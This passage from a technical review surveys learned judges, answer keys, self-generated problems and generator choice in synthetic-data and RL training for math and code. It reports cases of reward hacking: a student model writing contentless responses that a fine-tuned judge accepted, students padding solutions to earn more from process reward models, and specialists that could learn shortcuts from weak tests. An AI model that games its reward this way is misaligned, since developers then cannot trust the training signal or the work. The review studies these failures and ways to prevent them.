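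As a judge, the larger GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on very easy or very hard problems, or when the generator was strong. Newer judges are much better at math than GPT-4o, but so are the newer generators whose mistakes they have to find. This may be the most serious limit on learned judges for developers who want training data just beyond what current models can do.

### Judges that have the answer key

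Judging an answer is much easier with a key to compare it against. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) tested judges on 1,000 math, logic and general reasoning questions, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict 95.8% of the time with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. For most other models, accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points without the reference. The best reward model that worked without references picked the correct solution from a pair 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

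*From Accuracy to Robustness* examines whether a judge with the answer key can recognize correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, and what happens when a student model is trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four math datasets and had GPT-4o label them. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.93). On solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Hugging Face's rule-based checker accepted about 95% of the correct answers to MATH problems but only 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 collection. The share it accepted fell as the models generating the solutions got stronger.

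The researchers therefore built a hybrid that works like TinyV, with a language model rechecking only the answers that the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the hybrid, each using a different language model. "Recognized offline" is the share of correct answers among the rules' rejections that the language model recovered, averaged over the four datasets. The next two columns give averages over six math benchmarks, and the last gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on general science problems.

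| Second judge | Recognized offline (%) | Trained on DeepScaleR (%) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (%) | Trained on science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-verifier, another trained judge | 86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised the DeepScaleR score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Fine-tuning then made the judge more accurate on the 8,000 labeled solutions but worse as a reward. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while the student's accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The student had learned to write responses with no real content, which some judges accept. The 55.6% in the table is the best score before this collapse.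 Training also collapsed on the other two datasets, and on science the student ended slightly below its starting score of 36.4%.

The researchers then tested many judges directly with answers designed to mislead them. The results only partly predicted what happened in training. The untrained judge and general-verifier were often fooled, but neither student trained with them learned to exploit them. The researchers suspect that their 7-billion-parameter student was too weak to discover how to fool them. If so, both judges could fail when used to train a stronger student.

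The exception was xVerify, a family of judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Misleading answers almost never fooled them. In a training run with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, and the student reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence a judge that writes out its reasoning. Written reasoning did help judges working without a key, but they had to work out whether a solution was right, which takes reasoning that matching two expressions often doesn't require.

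Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct students with judges of different quality. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less on VerifyBench made the student worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. No judge scored between those figures, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range, and it could also vary with the student and the task.

The harm at 81% accuracy is surprising. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.62, so if the judge's errors were random, the student should still have learned, only more slowly. Either the student found errors it could exploit, or the judge was less accurate on the student's solutions than on the benchmark. A benchmark score can therefore be used to reject a bad judge, but the fine-tuned judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* shows that a high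 score doesn't guarantee the judge is good.

### Retraining the judge on current output

People who favor learned judges can fairly reply that many of these failures involve a judge that stayed the same while the student changed, and that developers can retrain the judge. Aggarwal and colleagues' judges helped most when trained on the student's own solutions. *Checking the Checkers* likewise cites a process reward model that became less accurate during reinforcement learning because its developers had trained it only beforehand.

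The review also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned judges on the kinds of responses that had fooled them. Across ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that the original judges' false positives had caused on two datasets. But when the researchers searched again for misleading responses, they found some that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Retraining fixes the weaknesses developers already know about, so they have to keep looking for new ones during training.

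It also needs labels showing which of the student's new solutions are wrong. If the problems have no answer keys, the labels must come from a stronger model or from people. For the strongest generators, there may be no stronger model.

### Using the judge only where the rule gives no help

A second reply is to leave most decisions to the ground-truth check. The hybrids in *From Accuracy to Robustness* do this by sending the judge only the answers that the rules reject. This protects the correct answers that the rules recognize, but a student can still exploit the judge because the wrong answers that the rules reject go to it. Every collapse in that study happened with a hybrid.

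VeriGate gives the learned judge a narrower role. When a group contains both passing and failing solutions, training proceeds as ordinary GRPO. VeriGate uses the judge only when every solution fails the check, a case in which GRPO learns nothing. This happens often. The two Qwen students that Agrawal and colleagues trained failed every attempt on 42% and 46% of MATH problems, and on about 80% of DAPO-MATH problems. An epoch of ordinary GRPO lowered these figures by only a few percentage points.

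The judge in VeriGate is a process reward model. If it gives step k of solution i the score $r_{i,k}$, each step receives credit for itself and everything that follows:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit of all the steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards. Suppose the steps of one failed dice solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and those of another score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Both begin equally well, but the first steps get credits of 1.2 and 1.9, because the second solution goes on to a sounder argument. Their advantages are +0.64 and +1.73.

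Agrawal and colleagues prove that a student gains nothing by raising or scaling all the credits for a problem equally, for instance by using a style that the judge scores higher everywhere. The proof doesn't cover padding. Credits add up over the remaining steps, so a solution with extra trivial steps seems able to earn more than a shorter one. Students padded their solutions in a similar way for Rahman and colleagues' judges.

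VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter student and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When the process reward model supplied the whole reward instead, the smaller student's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2%, according to *Checking the Checkers*. VeriGate uses the process reward model on the hardest problems, where the model's scores match correctness worst. But the correctness check has already rejected every sampled solution to those problems, so unless the check itself made a mistake, the model's errors can only affect how wrong solutions rank against each other.

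### Mixing in ground truth

The third reply is to buy or reuse a limited number of true labels. Egashira and colleagues' runs with an occasional perfect checker showed that a few such labels can limit the damage but may not prevent a collapse. The choice of problems to label also matters. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of students rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer, a signal even weaker than a trained judge. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

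A few answer keys are useful even if they aren't used in the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* regularly had the student answer 1,000 training questions and compared the judge's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. The gap between them showed that the judge was failing. A developer with some keyed problems can make the same comparison using the answer keys, and stop training when the judge's score rises but accuracy doesn't.

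### Where a learned judge is still the best option

When a problem has no answer key, tests or formal statement, the alternative to a learned judge is usually a vote among the student's own answers or no reward at all. A judge that makes many errors can still be worth using on such problems, provided it is clearly stronger than the student, its developers retrain it on the student's output, and someone uses problems with known answers to check whether its scores are diverging from actual correctness.

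For some problems, a program can't reliably compare an answer with the key. Aggarwal and colleagues found that using a strong model for the comparison made the most difference when the answers were complicated mathematical objects. The kind of checker mattered much less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers from competitions. The science results in *From Accuracy to Robustness* fit this, since the rule-based checker recognized only 47% of correct answers there and the best hybrid beat it by 3.6 points.

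Learned judges also work well for choosing among a few candidates, as the table for four samples suggests, particularly when the generator is moderately strong and the judge can still detect its mistakes. For larger sets, it may be safer to use the judge to adjust a vote than to rely on it alone. *Checking the Checkers* describes a tool-based verifier for which only 25 to 39% of approved answers were correct. Discarding answers based on its verdicts made training worse, but giving its approved answers extra weight in a majority vote beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

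## Using correctness to choose and train the generator

Developers also have to decide which model writes the data. In both OpenThoughts and *OpenThoughts-Agent*, students trained on data from weaker solvers did better than students trained on data from a stronger one, even though a stronger solver makes fewer errors and a filter discards less of its output.

### Good solvers are not always good generators

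*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared six generators at three jobs: writing new problems with solutions, writing solutions to existing problems, and improving existing examples. Its benchmark, AgoraBench, covers each job in math, code and general instruction following, for nine settings in total. In each setting, every generator wrote 10,000 examples from the same prompt and starting material, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set of examples. Including follow-up experiments, the study produced 1.26 million examples and 99 student models.

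Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares each student with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained from the same base model on more than 10 million examples:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{Meta's version} - \text{base}} \times 100$$

If the base model scores 30%, Meta's version 50% and the student 40%, the PGR is 50%. A negative PGR means the data made the model worse. The table shows the math and code settings, with the math figure first in each pair. The second column gives each generator's own average score on six benchmarks, and the last gives its average PGR over all nine settings.

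| Generator | Own score | New problems | New solutions | Improved examples | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 20.6 / 73.6 | 46.7 / 28.5 | 21.9 / −8.8 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 8.9 / 23.4 | 29.0 / 44.5 | 15.7 / 16.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 48.1 / 18.9 | 17.8 / −11.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 31.7 / 35.4 | −11.8 / 7.5 | 11.3 |
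| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 9.6 / 58.7 | 23.0 / 37.1 | −21.8 / 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 6.5 / 55.7 | 27.6 / 25.8 | −1.7 / 15.4 | 15.9 |

Kim and colleagues found no strong linear relationship between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates training data, either in the overall averages or in the individual settings. GPT-4o was the best at both overall. But when the models wrote new code problems, the smallest Llama model produced far better training data than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the largest Llama model, even though those two write much better programs.

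This result is weaker than a finding of no relationship. The overall comparison has only six data points, one per generator, and the researchers trained just one student on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the reversals. On new math problems, the best and worst solvers were also the best and worst generators. The researchers also trained on everything the generators wrote, right or wrong. A correctness filter could change the ranking, since it would remove more of a weak generator's output.

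Kim and colleagues tried to predict a student's improvement from the data, using the quality of the responses, the difficulty and variety of the problems, and how surprising the text was to the student. Five combinations of these measures and the generator's own problem-solving score explained about a third of the variation in PGR. PGR also depended on the prompt. Prompts that a researcher wrote in under ten minutes gave a PGR about 4 points lower than prompts refined over two hours or more, and requiring output in a structured data format lowered it by about 4.5 points. A benchmark score for the generator alone can't capture these differences.

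Price also affects the choice of generator. 50,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini cost 3.4 times less than 10,000 from GPT-4o, and they produced a better student model in math.

### Several cheap attempts or one expensive one

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this trade-off with an answer key to filter the solutions. A model's computing cost per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters P. If both models write solutions of about the same length, equal computing allows

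$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

solutions per problem. Gemma2-9B can therefore write three for every one by Gemma2-27B.

On a problem that both models usually fail, three attempts nearly triple the chance of at least one success. Three attempts by the smaller model are therefore more likely to solve the problem than one by the larger model if the smaller model's success rate is more than about a third of the larger model's. For example, if the larger model succeeds 8% of the time, a smaller model with a 4% success rate has an 11.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts. If the smaller model's rate is 1%, that chance is only 3%, and the larger model is the better choice.

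The researchers generated one solution per problem with the larger model and three with the smaller at a low budget, and ten and thirty at a high budget. On MATH, the smaller model solved 11% more problems at least once at the low budget and 6% more at the high one. It also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem, respectively. But solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning were 7% more common. One such solution calculated the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. It wrongly claimed that the dice must show 1, 3 and 6, then counted three arrangements and got the correct answer, 1/72. The dice must actually show 5, 6 and 6, which can be arranged in three ways.

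The extra coverage and variety outweighed the flaws. The table shows the relative increase in students' MATH scores when they trained on the cheaper model's solutions instead of the more expensive model's. The sizes of Google's Gemini 1.5 models are not public, so Bansal and colleagues matched them by price instead of compute, which allowed 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution.

| Student | Gemma, low budget (%) | Gemma, high budget (%) | Gemini, equal price (%) | Gemini, Flash at 15% of the price (%) |
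|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 19.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Even Gemma2-27B improved more when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's assessment, models trained on the smaller model's solutions were no more likely than those trained on Gemma2-27B's to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning.

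The advantage depends on the budget and the filter. When both Gemma models wrote one solution per problem, the larger one produced better students. Without an answer key, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong. A language-model judge reduced that to about 25%, but the larger model's data was slightly better with or without the judge. Flash kept its advantage over Pro in both cases. On MBPP, the smaller Gemma model won or tied at the low budget, and the results were mixed at the high budget, where the two models solved about the same number of problems. An accurate check therefore makes a weak generator more useful, because the developer spends compute on its wrong solutions but doesn't train on them.

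All four generators predate current reasoning models, whose solutions vary greatly in length. A model with a quarter of the parameters loses its compute advantage if it writes four times as many tokens per solution. The OpenThoughts comparison did use reasoning models, but with equal numbers of examples, so extra attempts can't explain why QwQ-32B produced better training data than DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewarding a model for writing problems

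A generator that writes problems needs a different reward from one that writes solutions. Under GRPO, a solver learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so several projects reward the problem generator according to the solver's success rate, s.

In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both roles. As the problem writer, it earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

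Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model and train them separately, one to write problems and the other to solve them. Their writer earns

$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|s - \tfrac12\big|$$

minus a penalty for writing similar problems in the same batch.

| Solver's success rate, s | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
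| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At s = 0.25, the two rewards are 0.75 and 0.5. R-Zero's reward and GRPO's learning signal both peak at a success rate of 0.5. *TTSR* (2026), which writes variations on questions the student has failed, also gives its highest difficulty reward at that rate.

Absolute Zero seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but the solver makes only a limited number of attempts, n. If its true success rate is p, it fails every attempt with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the writer then earns nothing. The expected reward is

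$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26. The rule for s = 0 therefore moves the best target well above zero, and more attempts would move it back toward zero.

The larger difference is that Absolute Zero gets its answer key by running code. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program produces the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The key is reliable even if the program does nothing useful.

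Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) trained models on problems they wrote themselves, given only one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and math benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 existing math problems, scored 48.6%, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8% from that version. So self-written problems came close to a curated set without clearly beating it.

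Rewarding the writer may account for little of the gain. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training the writer brought no substantial improvement over training only the solver. In R-Zero, the benefit depended on the model. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% on seven math benchmarks before training, 45.0% after training on problems from an untrained writer, and 49.9% after training on problems from a trained one. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 48.6%, 52.1% and 53.7%.

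### When a majority vote replaces the key

In R-Zero, the solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key because there is no program to run. The value s is therefore the share of answers that match that answer, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the writer produces the dice problem, and the solver answers 7/12 five times, 1/2 three times and something else twice. Then s is 0.5, the writer gets the full reward of 1, and 7/12 becomes the answer key. The next round of training then rewards the solver for miscounting. An ambiguous problem can get the same reward, because the solver's answers split between two readings.

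Rewarding difficulty makes this worse by selecting for wrong keys. Huang and colleagues keep a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of problems have a wrong key, and that 60% of those but only 20% of the others fall in this range. Then 14% of the remaining problems have a wrong key.

Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that 79% of the answer keys were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate measurement judged by Gemini, accuracy fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. Both judges make mistakes on hard problems, so the percentages are uncertain, but accuracy fell with both. When a single model wrote and solved the problems, only 34% of its keys were right by the fourth round.

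The solver's performance eventually fell as well. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, until fewer than half of its answer keys were right, and then declined sharply. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started declining after one round, when 71% of its keys were still right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong keys can't be the only cause, and suspect that training the models on their own output also made them less varied or strengthened their biases.

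The solver improved even though so many of its answer keys were wrong. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model was within a point of a version trained on human-labeled MATH problems. Some of that gain may have occurred because Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Two models derived from Llama gained only 2 to 3 points.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, also used majority votes, but they took the votes over GPT-4o's answers and trained a weaker student, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 500 synthetic problems that it could solve, but only rarely. The student's GSM8K score rose by 29.2 points to 91.7%, nearly as high as with the full set of human-labeled problems. A vote by a much stronger model adds information that the student lacks, so it works more like an ordinary answer key.

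Another remedy is to use several different solvers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) warns that supervision from a single model can settle on confident but wrong answers. It proposes rewarding the writer for questions on which several solvers disagree. Disagreement can reveal a mistake that only one model makes, but it doesn't by itself identify the right answer, and models with similar training may make the same mistake.

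### Adjusting the difficulty without training the writer

Sancaktar and colleagues give the solver's success rate to the writer as feedback instead of using it as a reward. Their writer, GPT-OSS-120B, produces a programming problem inspired by an existing piece of code. The same model, set to reason less, attempts the problem 32 times. The writer then sees the pass rate and a few successful and failed attempts, and revises the problem. If more than 65% of attempts passed, it makes the problem harder, and if none did, it makes it easier. This continues for six rounds, and the answers come from running code.

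One problem asked how many combinations of dice showing 2 to 6 add up to a given total, and the solver succeeded 87.5% of the time. The writer then limited the number of dice, and the success rate fell to 25%. A student therefore gets easier and harder versions of the same task, and can apply what it learns from the easier version to the harder one.

The researchers added 20,000 such problems to 25,000 from programming contests and kept the amount of training the same. All three students improved faster on code. The mixture also beat a set of 81,000 contest problems on most of the LiveCodeBench measures, so a smaller, more varied set was more useful than a larger set of real problems of the same kind. Math performance improved for two of the three students. However, a separate model tested the difficulty, so a problem at the right level for that model could be too easy or too hard for the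 student.

### Rewarding what helps the student

The success rate is only a guess at how useful a problem will be. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, try to estimate the usefulness directly. For a synthetic example z and a held-out example z′, they calculate

$$I(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(z'),\, u_i(z)\big)$$

Here $i$ counts passes through the training data, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. The vector $g_i(z')$ is the gradient of the student's error on the held-out example, and $u_i(z)$ is based on the gradient from the synthetic example, adjusted as the training algorithm would adjust it. If the two vectors point in similar directions, learning from the synthetic example should reduce the error on the held-out one.

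Fan and colleagues use this estimate to train a model that writes instructions for the generator. This model is rewarded with the estimated benefit if the resulting example passes basic checks on format, difficulty and safety, and penalized if it doesn't. The reward doesn't directly test whether the answer is correct. Correctness affects the reward through the held-out examples, so the method still needs some trustworthy answers.

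On history questions, a student trained this way scored 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for one trained on the best of eight existing datasets. The results in medicine were mixed, and the reward there used test questions from MedQA, which was also one of the benchmarks. Fan and colleagues did not test the method on math or code, where a correctness check would be the natural comparison.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, did include math, and used a much simpler signal. Their student model answers a set of existing questions, and they measure the probability it assigns to its own answers. The questions whose answers have the lowest probability go to a stronger model, usually GPT-4o, which writes similar questions with solutions. The student trains on these, and the process repeats. With the same number of examples,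 this worked better than generating all the data in advance.

Choosing questions by the student's uncertainty worked at least as well as having a large model grade the student's answers, and it took less compute. It also worked better than choosing them by the student's error on the correct answers. So correctness was not the best guide to which questions the student needed more of, though the student still depended on the stronger model to write correct solutions.

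### Training specialists and combining them

In 2026, several developers began training one model from several specialist teachers instead of looking for one generator that was best at everything. Lambert describes their method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers first fine-tune a general reasoning model, then train separate copies of it as specialists in different subjects. They train the specialists with established methods, which for math and code include reinforcement learning on answer keys and tests. Finally, they train a single student to imitate all the specialists. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use this method.

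In the last stage, the student writes its own solutions, and the specialist for that subject evaluates every token. In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Suppose the student, counting even sums of two dice, writes "21" with a probability of 0.6, and the math specialist would write it with a probability of 0.06. The reward for that token is −2.3. A final-answer check would give the whole solution a single 0.

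The specialist's probabilities replace a process reward model, and no one has to label steps. But they show only what the specialist would have written. If weak tests taught a coding specialist to take shortcuts, the student could learn them too, even though no test rewards the student directly.

### Can selection teach a model anything new?

Rejection sampling can only keep solutions that the generator has written, so a solution that the generator has zero probability of writing stays at zero. Reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts also starts from solutions that the generator samples.

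In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that this limit matters in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did extend that range, because the solutions came from outside the model being trained.

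To see how the curves can cross, suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of six problems and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem, k | pass@k before training (%) | pass@k after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 |
| 4 | 34 | 60 |
| 16 | 81 | 60 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 60 |

Training has greatly improved the model for someone who wants one answer, but the original model is the better generator for a developer who can filter 64 solutions per problem. The dispute therefore affects which model should write the data, and pass@k at the planned number of samples is a better guide to that choice than single-attempt accuracy.

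One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit for luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, counted a solution only if its answer was correct and a language model judged its reasoning sound. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts. This reply is weaker for code, where lucky passes are rarer.

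Researchers at Nvidia replied that earlier training runs had been too short. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the Nvidia model did poorly on *MATH-Beyond*, a set of math problems that small open models fail even with 1,024 attempts.

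These results are compatible, because a language model almost never assigns a solution a probability of exactly zero. If the chance of a correct solution is one in a million, sixteen samples will practically never include one. But training on easier problems can teach steps that the harder problem also needs. If that raises the chance to one in a hundred, sixteen samples have a 15% chance of including a correct solution, which training can then reinforce. Selection can therefore extend what the model solves in practice, provided there are problems of intermediate difficulty. Sancaktar and colleagues' adjustable problems are meant to provide these.

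The evidence for a narrow range comes mostly from small models and fairly short training, so it is weak evidence of a permanent limit. It is better evidence that rewarding only correctness tends to reduce variety, which matters when the trained model is then used to generate data.

### Checking output to prevent collapse

When models train on the output of earlier models for several generations, errors can accumulate and rare kinds of output can disappear, a decline researchers call model collapse. In 2024, Feng and colleagues studied whether selecting good output prevents it. They worked out the conditions under which it does for a simple classification problem, then tested selection on computing matrix eigenvalues and summarizing news. In both tasks, training on unselected output caused collapse, and selection prevented it even when the selector made mistakes.

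An imperfect checker can be enough to raise accuracy when each student is trained on the previous one's output. Suppose each new student has 0.8 times the odds of being right that its training data had. If the first generator is right half the time, accuracy falls to 25% after five generations without filtering. Filtering multiplies the odds in each generation by a factor that depends on the checker's error rates. Accuracy rises only if this factor exceeds 1.25. Over five generations, a factor of 2 raises accuracy to 91%, but with a factor of 1.1 it falls to 35%.

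This calculation assumes that the problems and the checker's error rates stay the same. In R-Zero, the problems get harder each round, and the checker is a vote among answers from the model being trained, so it tends to accept the model's most common mistakes. An answer key or a program's output doesn't get worse as the model changes, though the model may still learn to exploit its flaws.

Checking correctness also does little to preserve variety, since a thousand copies of one correct solution all pass. Capping the number of solutions per problem or removing near-duplicates limits repetition. Starting each round of fine-tuning from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM did, also helps, because a fine-tuned model's loss of variety then affects the next round only through the data it generated.
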